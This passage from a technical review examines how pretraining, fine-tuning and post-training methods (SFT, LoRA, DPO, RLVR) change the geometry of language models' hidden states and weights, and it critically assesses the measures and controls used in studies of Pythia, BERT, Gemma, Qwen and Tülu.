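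Billa computed the effective rank separately for each task, from the final-layer states of 200 examples. The rank dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task in every model, then recovered. The drop was larger in layers closer to the output. For modular arithmetic, the minimum was about 2 in models of all sizes, which would fit a known solution that arranges the numbers on a circle. For multiplication, the minimum increased with model size.

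The models usually learned the easy tasks during the collapse or soon after. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication took longer, and for these tasks Billa compared five measures in the smallest model. The table shows how often each measure reached its turning point before the model learned the skill, across eight combinations of task and level.

| Measure | Turning point came first | Quality of the signal |
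|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 8 of 8 | Clear fall and recovery |
| Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Effective rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Effective rank of the gradients of single examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient, an estimate of the loss landscape's complexity | none | No distinct turning point |

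Billa concludes that the effective rank of the hidden states is the only reliable precursor to learning. In all 54 combinations of task, model size and random seed at the middle level of difficulty, the rank reached its minimum before the model learned the hard task.

This record is less impressive than it looks, because the minimum always came within about the first 1,000 steps and the hard tasks are the ones that take longer than that to learn. Almost any event in the first 1,000 steps would have come first every time. For example, the learning rate finished its warm-up at step 1,000, which was also before the smallest model acquired any of the eight skills in the table. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the collapse predicted the order in which a model learned them no better than chance.

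The order of events also depends on the threshold for counting a skill as acquired. The log-probability of the correct answer improves gradually, long before accuracy reaches 50%. If the threshold is the point where this log-probability is halfway to its final value, the minimum in rank came first in 100% of the hard cases in the smallest model, but in only 22% in the model with 85 million parameters. Billa rejects this threshold because accuracy at that point is still 0–15%. That is reasonable for judging when a model can do a task, but the gradual measure seems more relevant to what sets off the learning, and by that measure some of the learning came before the minimum in rank.

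Billa found the same early collapse in three Pythia models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to show a gap between the change in geometry and the appearance of the skill, but on a logical deduction task Pythia-2.8B scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The effective rank on these prompts was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa counts a lead of about 49,000 steps, from the recovery to step 50,000. The collapse happens at the start of training for every task, so the size of the lead mostly depends on how late the skill appeared.

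### Information that the model cannot yet use

Probes give better evidence that hidden states change before behaviour. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a linear probe to predict the next token of the answer from the final-layer state. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it got no answers right, but the probe predicted 81% of the tokens correctly. In multiplication, the model with 85 million parameters got 47% of the answers right, while the probe's accuracy was 77%.

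The two scores measure different things, because the model had to get the whole answer right and the probe only had to get one token right. If errors were independent, 77% per token would give 0.77³, or 46%, for a three-digit product. That is almost the same as the model's own score, so the multiplication result may not be evidence of hidden knowledge. For copying, the same calculation gives 0.81⁵, or 35%, against 0% for the model, so a gap remains. Some of this gap may come from the probe, which is a trained classifier and can learn part of a task itself. Billa notes that a probe does well at comparing numbers even with the hidden states of an untrained network.

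*Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this problem by using unembedding matrices from other checkpoints instead of new probes. In Pythia-1B, hidden states from step 256 gave the lowest loss with the unembedding matrix from step 512, and states from step 512 did best with the matrix from step 1,000. This did not depend on the later matrix's mean, scale, row lengths or orientation. So early in training, the hidden states seem to contain information that the unembedding matrix can't yet turn into good predictions. This information accumulated while the effective rank was near its lowest point or recovering, so a low rank didn't prevent learning.

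### How an uneven spread could reinforce itself

In the toy model, strong directions get stronger, and a similar argument applies to transformers. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues treat the states around a token's typical position as points on a smooth, curved surface. If the curvature is 1, a state a small distance *t* along the surface from that position is only about *t*²/2 from the tangent plane, or 0.005 for *t* = 0.1. The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of products of states and error signals, so it should be much larger along the tangent directions than perpendicular to them. The layer then becomes more sensitive to the tangent directions, later gradients align with them even more, and the spread of the states becomes more uneven.

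The derivation gives only upper limits for both parts of the gradient. The gradient along the tangent directions could be small too if the error signals there largely cancelled, as opposite error signals do for similar states. So only measurements can show that the tangent directions dominate.

Bernas and colleagues ran such measurements on ten models. They could not observe the tangent directions, so they used the directions in which the activations varied most during the first 30% of training. They calculated the ratio of the gradient's squared length per dimension in the subspace spanned by these directions to that in an equally large perpendicular subspace. In the middle layer, this ratio fell from 59 early in training to 22 late in training for OLMo-1B, and from 21 to 2.3 for EuroBERT-610m, which learns by filling in masked words.

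The two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, but the activations vary much more in one than in the other. Because the activations are a factor in the gradient, the gradient's expected squared length along each direction would be proportional to the activations' variance there even if the error signals were random. A direction with 50 times the variance would have 50 times the expected squared gradient, even in a network that was learning nothing. The measurements do rule out the possibility that the error signals cancel along the high-variance directions. To show that training favours these directions more than their variance alone would explain, the control subspace would need to match their variance as well as their number.

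Bernas and colleagues connect the mechanism with word frequency. They followed each token's input embedding through the checkpoints after warm-up and measured its average distance from its mean position. Frequent tokens tended to move less in Pythia and SmolLM2, where the correlation between this distance and log frequency was about −0.5. The correlation was only −0.2 and +0.1 in two EuroBERT models. They infer that frequent tokens stay close to their mean positions, where the tangent argument works best.

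However, the correlation is about distances, and frequent tokens tend to have shorter embeddings. An embedding of length 2 that turns by 10 degrees moves 0.35, while one of length 1 moves only 0.17. Frequent tokens could therefore move less even if their directions changed just as much. Also, the correlation is about how far embeddings move during training, but the argument depends on how much hidden states vary between contexts.

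The explanations based on rare tokens and Adam concern the mean vector, whereas Bernas and colleagues subtract the mean before they compute the gradients. Their mechanism therefore can't account for a high average cosine, but it could help explain why the remaining variance lies in so few directions in some models. The alignment was mostly stronger early in training, and they conclude that anisotropy largely forms then and persists because later updates are smaller. That would fit the early growth and later plateau in *The Shape of Learning*, although the two papers use different measures.

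### What else changes at the same steps

The checkpoints in a series differ in several ways at once. The learning rate rises during the collapse and declines during compression. The numbers of tokens seen and weight updates grow together, but they can have separate effects. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compares two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 updates and the other in 200,000. A score for how abruptly the last layer changes the hidden state was 1.93 with fewer updates and 7.24 with more. Someone who saw this score rise during a single run might easily attribute it to what the model had learned from the data.

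The starting weights also affect how the geometry changes. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained networks to predict time series, starting either from random weights or from a pretrained language model. With random weights, the effective rank collapsed in nearly all layers. The pretrained model largely avoided this collapse, and the rank of its middle layers even rose. Random weights spread the hidden states almost evenly over all directions, so nearly any structure that a network learns will lower the rank at first. The early collapse may therefore reflect the random initial weights more than any skill the network learns later.

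In the same experiment, the language model's representations of text became more compressed while its predictions of text got worse. Its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 as it learned about time series.

Some changes may be accidents of a single run. *Learning to Read Out* combined fixed hidden states from step 47,000 of Pythia-1B with later unembedding matrices. The loss was 2.50 with the matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Pythia-160M had no such spike, so the published Pythia-1B checkpoint from step 116,000 seems to be faulty.

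Researchers can remove some of these confounds. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) compared how checkpoints of different ages respond to further training, and trained all of them at one fixed learning rate so their positions on the original schedule could not explain the differences. The same design would work for geometry. Researchers could continue training from a checkpoint at the end of the expansion phase without lowering the learning rate, and check whether compression still follows.

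To test for causes, Billa froze one of the smallest model's two layers during the first 1,000 steps. The model learned three-digit addition 14,000 steps later with the output layer frozen and 8,000 steps earlier with the input layer frozen. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. Even without freezing, the model needed 7,500 steps to learn the task in one run and 19,500 in another. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

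*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) reports clearer results from a transformer of about 2 million parameters. The model learned in stages to solve puzzles in which potions change the properties of stones. In one version, it first narrowed its answers from 108 possible stones to the eight in the current puzzle, and only later picked the right one. Freezing certain layers during certain periods delayed the stages that followed, so the changes in those layers mattered for later learning. But freezing a layer stops all changes to its weights, and Saha and colleagues did not set out to separate the changes that affect the angles between hidden states from those that don't.

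## Before-and-after comparisons: how far fine-tuning turns the hidden states

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it on several tasks from the same starting weights and compare each result with the original model. In most of these comparisons, hidden states turn more in later layers than in earlier ones. It is harder to say how much they turn, because the same change can look large by one measure and small by another.

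### Early studies of BERT

Much of the early work used BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned its 12-layer version on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), and parsing the grammar of sentences. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair of hidden states in the original model and again in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two lists. Like CKA, this correlation doesn't change if all the states are rotated together.

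The lower layers hardly changed. For MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7, while the grammar model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. Changes were larger on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. On SQuAD, performance dropped noticeably only when three or fewer layers could change, so the model could learn the task without changes to its lower layers.

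Zhou and Srikumar (2021, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*) grouped hidden states by their correct label and measured the gaps between groups. One of their tasks sorts prepositions into 40 functions. They fine-tuned BERT on this task or another one, then trained a small neural network to predict each preposition's function from the resulting hidden states.

| BERT fine-tuned on | Labels with a wider gap | Labels with a narrower gap | Average change in gap | Accuracy on preposition functions |
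|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition functions | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition roles, a related task | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so training on it favors bringing their hidden states together, as in neural collapse. Accuracy rises with the gaps in this table, but four models are little evidence that larger gaps cause higher accuracy. The gaps are ordinary distances, so they can grow when the states get longer or when they turn.

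Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, tested whether fine-tuning improves BERT by making its hidden states less anisotropic. They trained the model to rate how similar two sentences are, using the cosine between the sentences' average hidden states as the rating. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with the correct ratings from 0.54 to 0.84, but the hidden states remained highly anisotropic. Subtracting the mean and removing the 12 strongest directions raised the original model's correlation to 0.69 but lowered the fine-tuned model's to 0.82.

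They infer that fine-tuning concentrates information about the task in the strongest directions. But the loss of 0.02 is small, so the other directions must carry much of the same information. The task is also unusual because the cosine is the model's answer, and training changes it directly.

### Stable angles and changed features in Gemma 3

Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, updating all the weights. The tasks were MNLI, school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and writing function calls for software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each, but the last had only 50. Chopra compared the hidden states before and after training, then passed both sets through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the resulting lists of feature strengths. The table shows the average cosines at the end of training, using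 the largest SAE dictionary.

| Task | States, layer 7 | States, layer 13 | States, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

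For MNLI at layer 22, the angle was 16 degrees between the states (cosine 0.960) and 56 degrees between the feature lists (cosine 0.557). Much of the change came early, as the angles were already 14 and 42 degrees after 400 examples.

Chopra also subtracted the average movement of the states and looked at the directions of the movement that remained. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the remaining variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, the strongest direction accounted for only 17–33%. Chopra infers that early layers change in a broad, simple way and later layers in more varied ways. A few tokens with massive activations could also produce one dominant direction, so the analysis is worth repeating without them.

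To find out which features were involved, Chopra pushed the original states along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. Some had no obvious connection with the task. For example, four of the ten features listed for MNLI at layer 22 were about program code. Ten features are too few to show how common such side effects are.

Refusal was the only task with more switched features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). Chopra takes this as a sign that safety training mainly affects early layers. But every count is ten times the number of directions Chopra selected for analysis, which suggests that the counts reflect the length of the lists more than the amount of disruption. The cosines don't support the claim either, since refusal training turned the layer-7 states less than training on MNLI or mathematics did.

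### How a cosine of 0.96 can hide a large change

The high cosines between states and the low cosines between features can both be right, because an unchanged shared component keeps the cosines between states high. If it holds 90% of each state's squared length, and the rest keeps its length and has a cosine of *c* with its old value, the cosine between the whole states is

0.9 + 0.1*c*

For this to equal 0.96, *c* must be 0.6. The part that distinguishes one token from another has turned by 53 degrees, although the whole state has turned by only 16. The result depends strongly on the share of the unchanged component:

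| Share of the unchanged component | Cosine in the rest, if the whole has 0.96 | Angle in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 16° |
| 50% | 0.92 | 23° |
| 80% | 0.80 | 37° |
| 90% | 0.60 | 53° |
| 95% | 0.20 | 78° |

These shares are illustrations, not measurements of Gemma. To find out which row is closest to Gemma, one could subtract the mean state from each set and recompute the cosines.

The SAE may do something similar, because in Chopra's formula its encoder first subtracts a fixed vector from the state. If this vector is close to the mean state, the features mostly reflect the token-specific part, and their cosine should be much lower than the cosine between the whole states.

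Averaging over tokens before taking the cosine magnifies the shared component and can hide even more of the change. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, averaged BERT's states over tokens and found cosines close to 1 in the early layers and a marked drop after layer 10. The high values mainly show that the shared component stayed the same.

### Whether the features still describe the model

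The features could also change this much without a large change in the token-specific part. Suppose ten features are active, each with a strength of 1, just above its threshold. A slight rotation pushes four of them below their thresholds and lifts four others to a strength of 1. The old and new lists then share six of their ten active features, so their cosine is 0.6, although no feature's strength before thresholding needs to have changed by more than a few percent.

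The dictionary may also fit the fine-tuned model less well. Chopra correctly argues that, because the SAE stays fixed, any difference in its output reflects a real change in the states. But that change can be small, or it can lie in a direction that the dictionary describes badly. In the second case, the names of the affected features are a poor guide to what the model learned.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) provides some evidence that an SAE trained on the original model poorly reconstructs the changes that fine-tuning makes to hidden states. After fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instructions, Prasanth K subtracted the original hidden states from the new ones and passed the differences through such an SAE. The reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times the length of the difference, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. SAEs trained on such differences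 reduced the error to 0.34–0.65 times that length on new texts. However, the original SAE had learned to reconstruct whole states rather than differences between them, so its failure doesn't show that it would also fail on the fine-tuned model's states.

Prasanth K also compared the directions in the two dictionaries. On average, the cosine between a new direction and its closest match among the 16,384 old ones was only 0.071. The closest of 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. The paper instead uses a baseline of about 0, which applies to a single pair of random vectors. Most of the new directions are therefore about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions would be. Directions that had barely moved from their random starting values would give the same result, so this isn't strong evidence of new features.

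Chopra's result lacks two controls that would help interpret it. The first is to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model's states compared with the original ones. If the error rises sharply, the feature lists describe the new model poorly. The second is to turn each original state by the same angle as fine-tuning did, but in an unrelated direction, such as the difference between two other tokens' states. If the feature cosine also falls to about 0.56, the features are sensitive to any turn of that size. If it stays much higher, the direction in which fine-tuning moved the states matters.

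Chopra's table contains a hint that the direction of the turn matters. At layer 22, tool-calling training turned the states slightly more than refusal training did, yet its feature cosine was higher (0.873 versus 0.707). But the two tasks used different test texts, and tool calling had only 13.

### Which layers turn, and on which inputs

Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states of newer models most in the late layers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

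They also estimated how much each connection inside the fine-tuned model contributes to the task, based on how the output would change if the connection carried the signal from a corrupted prompt. The important components clustered in a few layers, which were often not the ones that had changed most. A component can be important without changing if pretraining had already made it suitable, so this mismatch doesn't show that the large changes were useless. A more direct test would put the original hidden states back into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, and see where performance drops.

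A large change in a late layer can also start in a much earlier one. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer Qwen model with 125 billion parameters on seven tasks in a row, each inflecting words in a different language. One version trained only a built-in memory table, which the second layer reads. The other two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The results table shows how far the hidden states moved on maths problems, relative to their original length.

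| What Wu trained | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table only | 0% | 4% | 9% | 35% | 36% |
| One LoRA addition for all seven tasks | 13% | 40% | 57% | 139% | 100% |
| A new LoRA addition for each task | 9% | 19% | 34% | 85% | 81% |

With the memory table, the change in the hidden states grew from 4% to 36% between layers 12 and 48, even though the weights of those layers stayed the same. These layers amplified a small change from earlier in the network, so the same rise in other models doesn't show that their late layers learned the most.

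The percentages include changes in length as well as direction. If the new state is ρ times as long as the old one and has a cosine of *c* with it, then

(relative change)² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − *c*)

The first term comes from the change in length and the second from the change in direction. At the input to the unembedding matrix, the second term made up over 96% of the squared change for all three methods, on both maths and programming problems. With a single LoRA addition, the states for maths problems became 17% shorter and had an average cosine of 0.45 with their old values, which gives a relative change of about 97%.

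That cosine is far below anything in Chopra's table, but it is weak evidence on whether larger models or LoRA cause larger turns, because Wu also used 35,000 training examples in total and a learning rate five times as high, and measured only the last token of each prompt. After the first task alone, the cosine was still 0.89.

None of the seven tasks involved mathematics, so fine-tuning can strongly affect unrelated texts. The size of the effect depends on what changes in the model. Training the memory table moved the layer-9 states by only 4% on maths problems. On inputs from tasks the model had already learned, later training moved these states by 31%. The table stores entries for short sequences of tokens, and these inputs share many sequences with the later tasks.

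Larger changes didn't consistently mean worse performance. The original model solved 55% of the maths problems. After training, it solved 53% with the memory table, 25% with one LoRA addition and 73% with a new addition for each task, even though the last method moved the states far more than the memory table did. Much of the difference in scores came from answers that the grading program couldn't read, so the scores partly reflect the format of the answers.

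Changes on a task's own inputs were more informative. For each combination of task and method, Wu measured how far the states moved after the model had learned the task and how much the loss on that task rose. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 in the Qwen model and 0.71 in a similar experiment with Llama-3-8B. Some connection is inevitable because the unembedding matrix stayed fixed, so the model's scores could only change through the hidden states. The order of the tasks probably also raises the correlation. Six tasks followed the first and only one followed the sixth, so the states for early tasks had more opportunity to move and the loss on those tasks had more opportunity to rise.

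### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix. LoRA keeps the pretrained matrix *W*₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and α is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

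A low-rank update can still change the hidden states substantially. With *r* = 1, the update adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output for every token. The multiple is proportional to the inner product of the incoming state with *A*, which is now a single vector. If *A* points along the shared component, this product is large and nearly the same for all tokens, so the update moves the states of almost any text. More generally, Wu argues that the disturbance depends on the size of each direction in the update and how strongly existing states point along it, not on the number of directions.

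Direct comparisons have nevertheless found smaller changes with LoRA. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that in layers 9–11, full fine-tuning lowered the CKA with the original model clearly more than LoRA did, while both methods left the first layer almost unchanged. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compares the methods at equal learning rates in CLIP, which matches images with text. At the highest rate it discusses, the entropy of layer-12 attention, a measure of how widely attention spreads, fell by 20% with full fine-tuning and by 12% with LoRA. However, equal learning rates don't ensure equally large updates, because the size of LoRA's update also depends on α, *r* and the product of two matrices.

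In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. LoRA often introduced "intruder dimensions", strong new singular vectors with a low cosine to every original one, while full fine-tuning almost never did. When the researchers weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict pretraining text and lost little performance on the new task. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, but the researchers measured angles between weight vectors, not between hidden states.

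They also found that LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But with other choices of α and learning rate, LoRA caused more. A fair comparison of how far the two methods turn the hidden states would therefore need models with equal accuracy on the new task, trained with several settings of each method.

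## Comparisons of training methods: supervised, preference and reinforcement learning

SFT, DPO and RLVR give a model different signals to learn from, so they might change its hidden states in recognisably different ways. Several groups report such differences. But controlled comparisons are rare, because developers usually apply the methods one after another, with different data and settings at each stage.

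### Effective rank in one post-training pipeline

Li and colleagues, who found phases of rising and falling effective rank in pretraining, also measured effective rank during the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B. AI2 made this model from Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The effective rank of its hidden states on web texts rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR.

They link the fall to less varied answers. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, they sampled 512 answers per problem and computed pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its DPO predecessor at pass@16, but both the DPO model and an earlier RLVR checkpoint beat it at pass@256.

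Such a reversal is easy to produce. Suppose a model solves each problem with 2% probability per attempt, so its pass@16 is 28% and its pass@256 is 99%. If training raises the probability to 50% on 70% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, both scores become 70%.

It is less clear that the lower rank caused the narrowing, because Li and colleagues measured rank on web texts but variety on maths problems. Tomihari's argument about rewarded tokens also predicts less varied answers, without requiring a fall in rank. The network's starting weights matter too. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small network on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then rewarded it for correct answers. This reinforcement learning eventually lowered pass@*k* in the pretrained network, but not in one that started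 from random weights.

A bigger problem is that RLVR came last, after two stages that had raised the rank, and used different data from either. The rank also rose and then fell during pretraining, without any change of method. Tülu is a single pipeline on a single base model, so its results can't separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of its data and its place in the sequence.

Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion during SFT reflects memorised instructions and makes the model less robust. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2 1B's pretraining on one dialogue dataset. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on that dataset but a higher loss on a related one. They had a higher effective rank before fine-tuning, but they had also seen more text, and either difference could explain the result.

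By another measure, CKA, reinforcement learning barely changed the hidden states. *PRISM* (2026) compares base models with versions after mid-training, a training stage between pretraining and post-training, and after subsequent reinforcement learning. Mid-training lowered the CKA with the base model to about 0.63 in the last layer on maths prompts, and to about 0.89 on Wikipedia text. Between the mid-trained model and the final one, CKA was close to 1 at every layer.

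This can be consistent with the falling rank in Tülu, because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. If training halves the variance of those ten, the effective rank falls from 6.3 to 4.1, but the CKA between the states before and after training is still 0.99.

### Persistent homology during supervised fine-tuning

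Persistent homology describes a cloud of points by how the points connect at different distances. For a given distance ε, two points are connected if they are no further apart than ε. At ε = 0, each point is a separate piece. As ε grows, pieces merge, and chains of connected points can close into loops, which later fill in. The method records the values of ε at which each piece and loop appears and disappears.

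If the points are the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, they merge into one piece at ε = 1, and the sides form a loop. At ε = 1.41 the diagonals also connect and the loop fills in, so the loop lasts from 1 to 1.41. A barcode is the list of all such intervals. Rotating or shifting the whole cloud leaves the barcode unchanged, but doubling every length doubles every interval. A barcode of hidden states therefore depends on their lengths as well as the angles between them.

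In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four models through fine-tuning on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. They describe these as three alignment objectives, but every run used SFT with LoRA and differed only in its data. The study can therefore show how the choice of data affects the models, but not how SFT differs from DPO or RLVR.

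At each checkpoint, the barcode was computed from the last token's hidden states for 250 prompts. The distance between the loop barcodes of consecutive checkpoints measured the speed of change. This speed rose and fell again within the first 50 steps, peaking at step 15 or 20 in Gemma 3 1B and at step 5 or 10 in the larger Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B.

To check that this pattern wasn't due to chance, Malhotra and colleagues calculated the share of all movement that fell in the first third of the checkpoints. They then shuffled the checkpoints and recalculated the share, thousands of times. The real order gave a significantly higher share in 11 of 12 model-dataset combinations. For three of the models, they also repeated the early part of training with three random seeds per dataset and tested whether the datasets produced different paths.

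| Model | Starting point | Early movement against shuffled order, *p* | Difference between datasets in the early phase, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Base model | 0.002–0.003 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Base model | 0.024–0.12 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.008–0.010 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | about 0.001 | 0.93 |

The early burst is therefore real and repeatable, but it looks the same whether the model is learning to be helpful or harmless. It may be a general feature of the first steps of fine-tuning. The shuffling test can't rule this out, since any run whose first steps have the largest effect would pass it. Fine-tuning on scrambled answers would show whether the burst still occurs when there is nothing useful to learn.

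Simpler measures, such as the movement of the mean state, also showed the burst. In Gemma, these measures returned to baseline by about step 35, while the loop barcodes kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology captures reorganisation that the simpler measures miss. But some of this later change could be noise, because a random cloud with the same number of points and dimensions also contains about 238 loops.

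By the end of training, the barcode statistics had moved in similar directions on all three datasets but by different amounts, usually most for harmless answers. Each dataset had only one full run, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the random seed.

The starting model seems to matter more. The entropy of the distances at which pieces merge fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini, the only instruction-tuned model. The refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 2–3% in the base models but reached 8–40% in Phi-3-mini. These differences could be peculiar to Phi-3. Even so, SFT changed the entropy in opposite directions, which makes it harder to recognise SFT by its geometry.

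### Rotation of singular vectors in the weights

A different set of angles belongs to the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

*W* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are perpendicular input directions, the columns of *U* are perpendicular output directions, and the singular values in Σ are the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction. Fine-tuning can change the singular values, rotate these directions, or do both.

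Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on tasks such as a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the harder test. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then declined, while accuracy under the old rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss if it started from an intermediate SFT checkpoint, but accuracy rarely exceeded the early peak.

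A broader experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B gave a similar result. The model's average score on six benchmarks unrelated to the training data was 55.3 before fine-tuning, 51.1 after SFT on reasoning examples, and 54.6 after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

The singular values barely changed in either stage. When Jin and colleagues put earlier singular values back into a later model, its performance stayed nearly the same. Restoring earlier singular vectors had a much larger effect. In Llama, restoring the vectors of the first ten or last five layers after SFT recovered some of the lost accuracy under the new rule. They conclude that the rotation of singular vectors matters more than changes in singular values.

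The test confirms that the weight changes matter, but not that rotation is a special mechanism. If the singular values are almost constant, restoring all the old singular vectors nearly restores the old matrix. Singular vectors can also turn a long way after a tiny change. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1.01 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.01 to both zeros changes the singular values by only 0.006 but turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees.

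The same example shows why these are not angles between hidden states. For any input, the outputs of the old and new matrices are at most 0.6 degrees apart. A layer's output can also turn a great deal while its weights stay fixed if its inputs change, as happened in Wu's experiment with the memory table.

Reported rotations also depend on how many directions the comparison includes. In one of Jin and colleagues' SFT runs, the rotation was 0.9 degrees for the leading 384 directions and 13.9 degrees for the leading 512.

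Jin and colleagues compared one attention matrix in the original model with the same matrix after SFT and after the later reinforcement learning. The two curves of angles overlapped, so rotation didn't distinguish the two methods in their experiment. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Path Not Taken* that RLVR rotates the leading directions less than SFT does. Both results can be true, because Jin and colleagues' final model inherited the rotation from SFT, and its curve would barely move if reinforcement learning added little rotation.

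Jin and colleagues also projected hidden states onto their two strongest directions. After reinforcement learning, the model had recovered accuracy, but in this two-dimensional view its hidden states were slightly further from those of the best supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint than they had been at the end of SFT.

In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues changed the rotation during training by removing from each SFT update the part that lay along the leading singular directions. Accuracy under the new card rule was higher than with ordinary SFT at 9 of 12 checkpoints (11.5% versus 6.0% at checkpoint 800, for example), and accuracy under the old rule was similar. Removing part of an update also makes it smaller, which could reduce forgetting by itself. Removing the part along an equal number of randomly chosen directions would be a useful control.

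### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

The size of a geometric change may not explain how much a model forgets. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, offers an apparent example of equal changes causing different amounts of forgetting. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics in several ways and measured how much of the original model's score each trained version kept, on average, on two general benchmarks. The original model solved 44.8% of the maths problems.

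| Training | Drift | Maths accuracy | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 51.2% | 100% |
| Aggressive SFT | 0.01093 | 42.0% | 83% |
| Distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 0.01092 | 46.6% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01098 | 47.2% | 99% |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 0.01470 | 51.2% | 98% |

In the distillation runs, the model being trained wrote the beginnings of answers and learned from another model's continuations of them. Distillation from the aggressive SFT model produced almost exactly the same drift as aggressive SFT, but much less forgetting. The run with the largest drift retained 98%.

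The drift statistic in this table is not an angle between hidden states. Nie samples partial answers from the original and the trained model, describes each by simple features of its wording, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets. With a function *k* that is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 for very different ones, the squared MMD is

MMD² = average *k* within set 1 + average *k* within set 2 − 2 × average *k* between the sets

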